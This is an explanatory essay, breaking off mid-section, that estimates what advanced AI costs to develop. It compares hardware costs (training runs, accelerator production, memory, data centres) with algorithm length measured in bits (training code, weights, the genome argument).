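# Hardware cost and algorithm length in estimates of what AI costs to develop

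## What is being compared: dollars of hardware and bits of algorithm

Developing an advanced AI system takes computing hardware and an algorithm to run on it. Forecasters measure the hardware in dollars. The natural unit for an algorithm's length is the bit, the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice, and a bit has no general market price. Estimates of what future AI will cost depend on how much computation a system needs, what that computation costs, and how hard the right algorithm is to find. The dollar figures come from chip prices, rental rates and company filings, while the theory of algorithm length dates from the 1960s, when Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each developed it independently.

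Most of today's AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a short program combines with an input, such as a question, to compute an output. Training sets the weights. A training program runs the model on a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. All of this consists of additions and multiplications. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, and researchers state the size of a training run as its total FLOP. Developers do the arithmetic on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

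### Four things called the cost of an AI system

Published figures for "the cost of AI" differ by factors of thousands, mostly because they cover different things.

The narrowest measure of development cost covers only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Research compute includes final runs and also the computation a developer uses to try out ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and train models that it never releases. The cost of the whole research effort also includes salaries and data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, they put the share of final runs at 22.6%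 (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). These are shares of dollars, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

A company's yearly spending covers still more, since it includes the computation that answers customers' queries. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. By the end of September, compute costs had reached $18.8 billion, out of operating expenses of $34.5 billion, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports from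 the amended filing. Outsiders cannot work out any one model's cost from these totals, because Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Companies also spend money on infrastructure, meaning data centres and the machines inside them, which many companies will use over many years. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, reports $156.1 billion of capital expenditure by the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) in the first quarter of 2026. If the trend continues, this spending would reach $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so these totals should not be read as the price of making the best models.

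Long-term contracts are also hard to compare with other spending figures. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. That total covers many years, while the $18.8 billion above covers nine months. Adding it to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure could count the same chips twice, once as Google's or Amazon's investment and again as Anthropic's rent.

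### Four prices for the same hardware

Even with the scope fixed, one accelerator has at least four prices.

Production cost is the cost of manufacturing a chip, excluding design, software and the seller's profit. It can be far below a selling price, as estimates for Google's TPUs illustrate. Google rents out TPUs but does not sell them, so Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, had to estimate what one costs Google. For the fourth-generation TPU of 2021, they got $2,203 from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from the price of a GPU with equivalent performance. They considered the first figure too low because it omits research and development, and the second too high because it includes another company's markup, so they used the geometric mean, about $5,200.

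Acquisition cost is what a developer pays up front for hardware. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a chip by about 1.64 to get its share of the cost of a complete server, then by 1.23 to add the network that joins the servers into a cluster. The total is roughly twice the price of the chip, excluding the cost of a building.

A cluster still exists after a training run ends, so charging its whole price to one model would overstate what that model used up. The amortized cost is the part of the hardware's value that disappears during the work. Here Cottier and colleagues apply a simple rule: hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is the rate at which newer chips improve in performance per dollar. If A is the acquisition cost, the value after t years is

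value = A × 10^(−0.14 × t)

Hardware keeps about 72% of its value after one year and about half after a little over two years. The hardware cost of a training run is the hardware's value when the run starts minus its value when the run ends. Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $100 million and starts training a year later, when it is worth $72 million. A run of 33 days, the median length in the dataset, uses up about 2.9% of that, or $2.1 million. Chips lose value even without wearing out, because better ones come onto the market.

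The best-known example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run cost $40 million in amortized hardware and energy, and that the hardware it ran on cost $800 million to acquire. A newcomer without a cluster would have needed to raise the $800 million. The $40 million covers only what the run consumed, and assumes the owner had other good uses for the machines before and after. If the cluster had stood idle for the rest of its life, the owner would have to charge far more than $40 million to GPT-4. For GPT-4's whole development, including experiments, Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortized hardware cost of $90 million.

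None of these numbers is precise. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which would put GPT-4's final run anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. Acquisition costs are known more precisely, to within a factor of two. Changing the depreciation rate to 0.10 lowers costs by only 15% on average, and changing it to 0.18 raises them by only 10%. The estimates leave out the data-centre infrastructure around the cluster and the cost of acquiring training data.

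Rental cost is the price of an hour on somebody else's accelerator, and it gives the most direct route from FLOP to dollars. Denain and Wu use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu give ranges of 15% to 35% for utilization in the main phase of training and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which put the cost of the same run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

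Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high, on average, as their amortized method. They preferred the amortized figure because developers at the time usually owned their hardware or had private deals. That reasoning needs some updating, because Anthropic and OpenAI, as of 2026, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Their rental costs depend heavily on the contract. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Citing the filing, CNN Chile reports that the two main causes were $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year agreement.

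### Measuring an algorithm in bits

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated language. Any object has many descriptions, and the length of the shortest possible one is its Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it for a string x of zeros and ones as

K(x) = the smallest l(p) + l(y) for which p(y) = x

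where p is a program, y is any input that the program reads, l is length in bits, and p(y) = x means that the program prints x and then halts. A string of ten thousand ones has a tiny complexity, because a program of one line prints it. So do the first million digits of π. A string of coin tosses has a complexity about equal to its own length, and most strings are like this: fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

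The definition depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Any Java program that prints x can be turned into a LISP program that prints x by putting a Java-to-LISP compiler in front of it. The complexity of x in LISP therefore exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of that compiler, and the same argument works in the other direction. So the complexities of x in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, a result called the invariance theorem.

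The size of the constant matters here. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who supposed that estimates made in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) reports that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large and greatly affect estimates for short strings. It stops mattering for long strings, as the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out using LISP and Python as the example. The constant therefore matters little for a file of billions of weights, but it may matter for a training program, which can be much shorter. A stated length for such a program means little unless it specifies the language and which software libraries count as part of it.

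Also, no program can compute K(x) for every x. A compression program gives an upper bound, but a shorter description that nobody has found may always exist. Any measured length of code or weights is therefore also an upper bound.

"The algorithm" behind an AI system can mean the training program, the training data, or the weights, each of which has its own length. The training program is the code that turns data and computation into a trained model. The training data is not an algorithm in the everyday sense, but it shapes what the finished system does. The weights, together with a short program, make up the system that people use.

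Running the training program on the training data produces the weights, so the program, the data and the random numbers used along the way together describe the weights. If the run is exactly repeatable, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights can exceed the combined length of those ingredients by at most a constant. But recovering the weights from that description means repeating the whole training run. The number of bits doesn't indicate the hardware cost, because Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time. A description that takes a second to unpack counts the same as one of equal length that takes a hundred days on thousands of accelerators.

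### When a bit costs money

The rental price of a FLOP is known to within a factor of a few. The price of a bit depends on whether the payment is for finding an algorithm, writing it down, obtaining a copy or storing it. One of these can be expensive and another nearly free for the same file. Length alone doesn't determine the cost. A string of a million random bits has about the highest complexity possible for its size, yet anyone can make such a string by tossing a coin.

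OpenAI's 2024 spending shows the gap between the cost of finding an algorithm and the cost of obtaining one already found. About $4.5 billion of its research compute went to work other than the final runs of released models, including the search for methods that work. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the leader what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The competitor would end up with much the same bits. Their evidence that followers save in this way is thin, though. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that can skip experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

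### Three laboratories

A thought experiment keeps these distinctions clear. Three laboratories all want a working copy of the same advanced AI system, and each receives only one gift.

The chip laboratory receives all the accelerators that the original developer used, which by the factors above make up about half the value of a cluster. It still has to pay for servers, networking, a building and electricity. It also needs training data and a training program. The price of the program depends on whether a good one is already public or the laboratory has to find one by experiment.

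The code laboratory receives the training program, so it can skip the search for a method, but it owns no hardware and has no data. Its cost depends on whether we count the amortized cost of one final run, the cost of renting hardware, or the cost of buying a whole cluster. It also depends on how many new experiments the laboratory needs if its data or chips differ from those the original developer tuned the code for.

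The weights laboratory receives the finished weights and the short program that runs them, so it doesn't have to pay for training. It still needs accelerators to run the system, and a great many of them if it wants many customers.

Now suppose that the laboratories want next year's better system instead of a copy of this one. How much would each gift still save?

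## What it costs to make the hardware

The chip laboratory's gift, a full set of accelerators, is the easiest of the three to price because the companies that make and sell accelerators publish at least some of their figures. Even so, its value depends on which figure is used, since developers pay roughly five times what the accelerators cost to manufacture.

The cost of making AI hardware depends on where in the supply chain we measure it, because each seller's price is the next buyer's cost. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints circuits onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Packaging joins the dies to memory chips. The chip's designer, usually Nvidia, sells the result. Other firms may build it into servers, and a data centre supplies power and cooling.

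### From a wafer to an accelerator

The B200, an accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, about $1,000 for losses in packaging and $900 for the two logic dies. The remaining $500 or so covers auxiliary parts, such as the circuit board and power delivery.

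The logic dies do the arithmetic. Each measures about 800 mm², and Epoch AI estimates that a wafer from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes them, costs $17,000. A wafer is 300 mm across, which is enough area for 88 such dies, but rectangles fit badly into a circle and a standard approximation gives about 64 whole ones. If every die worked, each would cost $266. Many don't work, because one flaw can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain a flaw than a small one. The share that works is the yield, which Epoch AI puts between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. At 60%, the cost is

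$17,000 ÷ (64 × 0.6) = $443 per working die

and the pair costs $885. At 40% the pair would cost about $1,330, and at 70% about $760. Even the worst case is under 5% of the selling price.

A B200 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic dies and feed them data quickly. At $15 per gigabyte, this memory costs $2,880, and Epoch AI's range of $14 to $17 per gigabyte gives a total of about $2,700 to $3,300. Suppliers negotiate each contract separately, so the true price could vary considerably with the contract's volume and length.

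Packaging has no public price. TSMC does it with a process called CoWoS, which mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Epoch AI estimates the cost from TSMC's revenue. It takes the share that comes from advanced packaging, then the part of that share due to CoWoS, then Nvidia's part of CoWoS, and divides by the number of Blackwell units. Nvidia's part is the weakest step, because there are reports of its share of CoWoS capacity (63% to 70%) but not of its share of CoWoS revenue. Nvidia's large packages probably cost more than average, so Epoch AI multiplies the capacity share by a factor between 1.0 and 1.3.

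Then there are the packages that fail. A flawed die is a cheap loss, because it happens before anybody has attached anything to it. Packaging comes later, when two good dies and all the memory are already in place, and if the finished package fails its test, nobody can get them out again. So a bad die wastes $266, while a bad package wastes about $3,800 of working parts. If y is the packaging yield, the loss per good unit is

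loss = (die cost + memory cost) × (1/y − 1)

With a yield of 80%, this gives $3,800 × 0.25 = $950. Epoch AI allows for yields from 65% to 95%, and its interval for the loss runs from $420 to $1,700, a wider range than the entire cost of the logic dies. The formula doesn't apply to the auxiliary parts, because they are added after the test. It also doesn't apply to packaging, because dividing TSMC's revenue by the number of good packages already includes the cost of failures.

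This implies a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of around 80% on the chip. Nvidia's actual margin on Blackwell is probably lower, because most of the revenue comes from servers and racks, whose other components likely have lower margins.

### Memory has become the largest cost

Memory commonly costs more than logic in AI chips, as it does in the B200. Epoch AI made similar parts lists for the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, multiplied them by production volumes, and worked out each component's share of total spending. The table gives two ranges for each share. The first comes from varying the cost of that component alone, between its 5th and 95th percentiles. The second, wider range comes from also setting the cost of every other component to the opposite extreme.

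| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%; 42–62%) | 63% (60–67%; 54–73%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%; 10–20%) | 13% (10–16%; 9–19%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%; 12–27%) | 15% (11–19%; 9–22%) |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% (13–18%; 11–21%) | 10% (8–10%; 7–12%) |

The narrower ranges for memory don't overlap, but the wider ones do, so the rise is fairly certain unless several estimates are badly wrong in opposite directions at once. The small fall in the share of logic dies is well within the uncertainty.

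Total spending on these components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes memory's growing share of spending to the amount of memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200. At the B200's price of $15 per gigabyte, a B300's memory would cost $4,320.

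In 2026 the price per gigabyte seems to have risen as well. Nvidia told investors in August that memory prices kept rising faster than expected and would reduce its margin, according to TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia was still absorbing higher component and manufacturing costs to honour prices it had already agreed with customers. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and the company attributed the increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

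Nvidia has not published the size of the rise in memory prices, but its margins give a rough idea of the effect. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it spent 25.2 cents to produce each dollar of sales. For the next quarter it expects a margin of 71% to 72%, or 28 to 29 cents per dollar, an increase of 11% to 15%. Memory accounts for only part of that increase, because some of it comes from starting production of a new generation, Rubin. If the price of all the memory Nvidia buys had doubled, its costs would have risen much more, although long contracts may be delaying the full effect.

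A shortage explains both the rising price and the long contracts. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that SK Hynix has sold all of its 2026 production and is no longer taking new orders for its major memory products. Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). That profit covers the whole company, not only memory.

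Before memory, the scarce part was packaging. From late 2024 to early 2025, the four chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then added capacity, and by the second half of 2025 the same four companies were taking nearly all of the world's HBM. Logic was less of a problem. AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and logic to become a more serious constraint as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes.

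### Plants, lithography machines and designs

A parts list gives the cost of making one more chip in factories that already exist. It leaves out the cost of designing the chip and of building and equipping them, which is nearly the same whether the factories make one chip or five million.

TSMC's plants are the largest item. Its capital expenditure was $13.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $40.64 billion over nine months, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The third-quarter figure is about 30% of that quarter's revenue. TSMC had said earlier that it would spend up to $64 billion for the year, a record, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. It is building or equipping about 20 plants at once, compared with its usual pace of four or five, and has committed $265 billion to its Arizona site. Not all of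 this is for AI, since TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars. Memory plants cost less, at $15 billion to $20 billion each by CSIS's figures, but they too take several years to start producing.

The most expensive machines in the plants are for lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of an ordinary EUV machine at €170 million to €200 million and that of the newest type, called High-NA, at about €350 million. Recent sales suggest a somewhat higher price. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML took in €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each.

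Few of these machines exist. ASML's 2025 sales included 48 EUV machines, four of them High-NA, according to *Financial performance* in its annual report. ASML expects demand to exceed what it can produce in both 2027 and 2028. Its gross margin has risen from 52.8% in 2025 to 54.0% in the second quarter of 2026 (ASML, 2026) and 57.5% in the third. Some SK Hynix customers have reportedly offered to pay for its EUV machines, so a buyer of accelerators may now be financing equipment three steps up the supply chain.

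The parts list partly includes these costs. TSMC prices its wafers high enough to cover its plants, including the ASML machines in them. Every price on the list also includes a supplier's margin. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. If the same margin applied to the wafers for the B200, the $900 pair of dies would have cost TSMC about $300 to make. So the $6,400 is Nvidia's cost, and the cost to the whole supply chain, with every supplier's margin removed, would be lower.

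The parts list omits chip design. According to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026), Nvidia spent $7.5 billion on research and development in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 58% more than a year before. That figure covers the whole company, including software and graphics chips for PCs, so it isn't the cost of designing one accelerator. How much design adds to the cost of each chip depends on how many are sold. If a design costs $2 billion, it adds $400 per chip for a company that sells 5 million, but $40,000 per chip for a newcomer that sells 50,000, which is more than the price of a B200.

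Design costs also complicate the contrast between hardware and algorithm. The foundry receives a chip design as data that specifies the shapes to print in each layer. Like a training program, the design is expensive to work out but costs almost nothing to copy. The chip laboratory in the thought experiment benefits from the design built into its accelerators, but it can't use them to make more. Nvidia also spends part of its research budget on software that helps programs run fast on its chips, so buyers of the hardware are partly paying for code.

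Manufacturing depends on costly knowledge too. Blackwell's packaging yields were low early in production and have since improved. By the formula above, raising the yield from 65% to 80% cuts the loss per good unit from about $2,050 to $950, with the same materials. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because it was starting volume production with its newest process. An estimate that assigns all spending on chips to hardware and all spending on code to algorithms therefore counts a good deal of research as hardware.

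### A one-gigawatt data centre

To train a model, accelerators need a building, networking, electricity and cooling. Epoch AI estimates the yearly cost of a hypothetical data centre, typical of those that large American cloud companies own and run, with one gigawatt of power for computing equipment. It assumes that all the servers are Nvidia GB200 racks, each with 72 Blackwell GPUs. The estimate is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt.

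To add a purchase made once to a bill that arrives every year, the model converts the purchase into an equal yearly charge, much like the payments on a mortgage. The multiplier is the capital recovery factor:

factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where n is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors could have had on the same money elsewhere. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. A dollar of servers therefore costs 24 cents a year and a dollar of building only 13 cents, since the building lasts longer. Land gets no such factor because it doesn't wear out, and the model charges only the return that the money tied up in it could have earned.

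The electricity bill follows from four inputs. The computing equipment can draw 1 gigawatt, or 1,000,000 kilowatts. On average it draws 71% of that. (This is utilization of power, not the utilization of FLOP in the previous section.) For each kilowatt that reaches the equipment, the facility uses 1.14, because cooling and other losses take the rest. A year has 8,760 hours and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents, so

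1,000,000 × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

which is 7% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost by only 7%. But power can still limit how fast a company builds, and the model assumes that the grid supplies all of it. A data centre that generated its own electricity would probably cost more to build.

The assumed life of the servers affects the yearly cost far more than electricity does. The yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Several combinations of life and discount rate produce a factor of 0.24, including five years at 6.4%. At that rate, the factor would be 0.38 for three years and 0.18 for seven. Removing two years raises the yearly cost more than adding two years lowers it, because the same purchase has to be paid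 off in much less time, while two extra years only reduce each payment slightly.

These totals also give a rough estimate of the purchase price of the servers and networking. A price of about $33 billion would explain the $4.5 billion increase in the three-year case, and one of about $26 billion would explain the $1.5 billion decrease in the seven-year case. The lower figure fits better, because at a factor of 0.24, $33 billion of equipment would cost $7.9 billion a year, leaving nothing for the building after electricity. Equipment bought for $26 billion would cost about $6.2 billion a year, nearly three quarters of the total. These figures are approximate because the published totals are rounded.

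The depreciation rule from Cottier and colleagues would leave a chip with about 38% of its value after three years, but rental prices reported in 2026 point to slower depreciation. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and rents for the B300 were more than 60% higher than at its introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Both figures come from Nvidia's interim chief executive, who has an interest in showing that the company's chips hold their value, and the Hopper figure is a maximum. Still, they suggest that during a shortage an old accelerator can be worth keeping for longer than its technical obsolescence would imply. If supply catches up, a three-year life could become realistic again.

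### How much of the cost is fabrication

Making the accelerators accounts for around 7% of the total annual cost, by a rough estimate from the figures above, although people sometimes say that advanced AI is expensive because chips are expensive to fabricate. By the factors from Cottier and colleagues, accelerators make up about half the price of a cluster, so they account for about $13 billion of the $26 billion of equipment, or $3.1 billion a year. If a chip that sells for $35,000 costs $6,400 to produce, manufacturing accounts for 18% of that annual spending, or about $570 million. This is about as much as the data centre's electricity supply costs per year. The logic dies alone come to about 1% of the total.

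If memory doubled in price, a B200's memory would cost another $2,900, and packaging losses would grow by about $760 because each failed package would destroy more expensive memory. The production cost would rise from $6,400 to about $10,100. The buyer's price would depend on the seller, as the table below shows for a chip that starts at $35,000. In the last two rows, memory stays at its old price, and Nvidia gives up its profit in the first and its entire margin in the second.

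| Change | Price of the chip | Cost of the cluster | Yearly cost of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory doubles and Nvidia absorbs it | $35,000 | no change | no change |
| Memory doubles and Nvidia passes on the extra dollars | $38,700 | +5% | +4% |
| Memory doubles and Nvidia keeps its percentage margin | $55,000 | +28% | +21% |
| Nvidia makes no profit but still pays its operating expenses | $9,200 | −37% | −27% |
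| Nvidia's whole margin vanishes | $6,400 | −41% | −30% |

The row without profit uses NVIDIA's own accounts. Of every $100 in revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about $25 went to production and $8 to operating expenses, mostly research and development. The remaining $67 was operating profit. So most of the margin does not repay design costs, at least not those from the same quarter. Some of the profit may reward risky research from years ago, but the current research budget would have to be many times larger to account for a profit of this size.

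These percentages are rough, partly because the breakdown of a cluster's cost comes from servers older than the GB200. Servers also contain ordinary memory outside the accelerators, which also got more expensive in 2026, so a general rise in memory prices would have a larger effect than the table shows. Nvidia also earns a margin on some of the other equipment in the racks, so the last two rows are underestimates. These corrections are unlikely to change the order of the effects, though. Removing the seller's margin would change the buyer's cost several times as much as doubling the memory price, unless the seller also raised its margin in dollars when memory prices rose.

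Nvidia's position in 2026 has been somewhere between the first two memory rows. It kept to the prices it had already agreed, and it plans new pricing for its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027, to recover some of the higher costs. It expects its gross margin to return to 72% or 73%, slightly below October's 74.8%. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how much prices will rise or for which products.

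Large buyers can avoid part of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips, as Google and Amazon do, though even Google still buys from Nvidia. They then pay for the design themselves, which makes sense only at high volume, and they still need TSMC's wafers and the same scarce memory.

Cheaper chips might not save much money for a developer who rents them. While accelerators are scarce, the rent depends on what customers will pay. If Nvidia gave up its margin, cloud companies could buy chips for a fraction of the current price and still charge the same rent. The developer's bill would fall only once there were enough new chip plants, memory lines and data centres to make cloud companies compete for customers.

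## How long the algorithm is: code, genome and weights

A working training program for a language model fits on a few sheets of paper, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, about a hundred million times the length of the program. The human genome, which several writers use to guess how long an algorithm for intelligence has to be, lies between the two.

### The training program

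Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single 200-line Python file that trains a small language model without any outside libraries. It contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into units called tokens; a neural network; code that calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error; a rule for adjusting the weights; and the loops that run all this. Karpathy considers this the full algorithmic content of such a system and writes that "everything else is just efficiency." On a laptop, the program takes about a minute to train a model with 4,192 weights, which can then make up plausible names.

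But efficiency greatly affects cost. If plain Python managed ten million operations a second, the run of 10^24 FLOP that costs about $2.2 million on rented chips would take 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years. Much of the extra length in a practical training program is code that makes it run faster.

Two of Karpathy's other programs give an idea of how much longer the code gets. *nanoGPT* has two main files of about 300 lines each and reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about four days on a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips. *nanochat* covers every step in making a chatbot, from preparing text to serving the finished model on a web page. It has around 8,000 lines, and a suitable server rents for about $24 an hour (Willison, 2025). With no change in the length of the code, four hours of training ($96) produces a model that can hold a conversation, and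 twelve hours ($288) produces one slightly better than GPT-2.

*Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* (2025) gives nanochat's size as about 334 kilobytes (2.7 million bits) over 8,300 lines. This size looks like an estimate, because it equals the page's count of 83,497 tokens at four bytes each. That is 40 bytes per line, and at the same rate microgpt would be about 8 kilobytes. Both sizes are for uncompressed text, so the information content is lower.

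The nanochat figure also leaves out PyTorch, the library that does most of the program's arithmetic. PyTorch has well over a million lines, or more than 40 megabytes at the same number of bytes per line, so including it makes the "algorithm" over a hundred times longer. The leading developers' production code is probably much longer than nanochat, since it has to keep thousands of chips working together, but they don't publish it.

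In a podcast interview on transcript.lol, the programmer John Carmack predicted that the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across the board, will also be short, likely "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions". At 40 bytes per line, that is between 0.4 and 4 megabytes. *John Carmack*, by cwejman, quotes him as saying that one person could write it. Carmack runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and his prediction is a judgement rather than a measurement. Programs like nanochat make it more believable, but they can't show whether getting from a weak chatbot to AGI would mostly take more computation or many more lines of code.

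### The weights

The length of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes an open model with about one trillion weights, which the company released at 8 bits each. That makes 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte, about three million times the length of nanochat's code.

A model's weight file can be much longer than the information in it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured how much models can store by training hundreds of small ones on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can only reduce its error by storing them, and the amount stored stops growing once the model is full. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83, so nearly all the added bits stored nothing.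 *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used made-up biographies instead and found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with 8-bit parameters.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 could hold 250 to 450 gigabytes of information. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments used models hundreds of times smaller, and K2 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

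The training program and training data together also describe the weights, but for K2 this description is longer than the weights themselves. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. English text carries about 1 bit per letter, according to *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. At four letters per token, the data comes to around 6 × 10^13 bits, several times the length of the weights file, so most of what was in the data is missing from the model.

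### The genome argument

None of this says how short a program could be and still learn as well as a person does. Since people do learn, some writers look for an upper limit in human biology. The argument goes like this:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome contains 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
2. The genome specifies how to build a brain, including the machinery that lets the brain learn.
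3. So 750 megabytes are enough to describe that machinery.
4. An AI that learns as well as a person therefore needs a learning algorithm no longer than this.

Franz (2015) makes a version of this argument in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*. He points out that the genome would fit on a compact disc and is much smaller than Microsoft's Vista operating system, and concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple compared with modern software. (His figure for the genome, 715 megabytes, is the same quantity in units of 1,048,576 bytes.)

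The arithmetic in the argument is correct, but a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. A lizard's genome placed in a human egg would presumably not grow into a lizard. In algorithmic information theory, the genome would be a program in a particular language, and the egg, the womb and the laws of chemistry would be its interpreter. A fair comparison with Python code would add the interpreter's length to the genome's. This may add little, because the genome encodes most of the cell's machinery for reading it, but no one has measured the added length.

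I think the last step is the weakest for anyone interested in cost.

The obvious way to turn the genome into a computer program is to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo. Such a program might well be short, but running it would take far more computation than any data centre can supply. The genome therefore limits the length of a learning algorithm only if running time doesn't matter. A program that learns equally well on real accelerators at an affordable price could be longer than the genome. It could also be shorter, because the genome includes instructions that an AI doesn't need, such as those for building a liver.

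### Smaller estimates from the same genome

Most of the genome has no known function, and several writers leave that part out. In *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, qudent counts 10% to 15% of the genome as relevant, which leaves 75 to 115 megabytes to specify the whole body.

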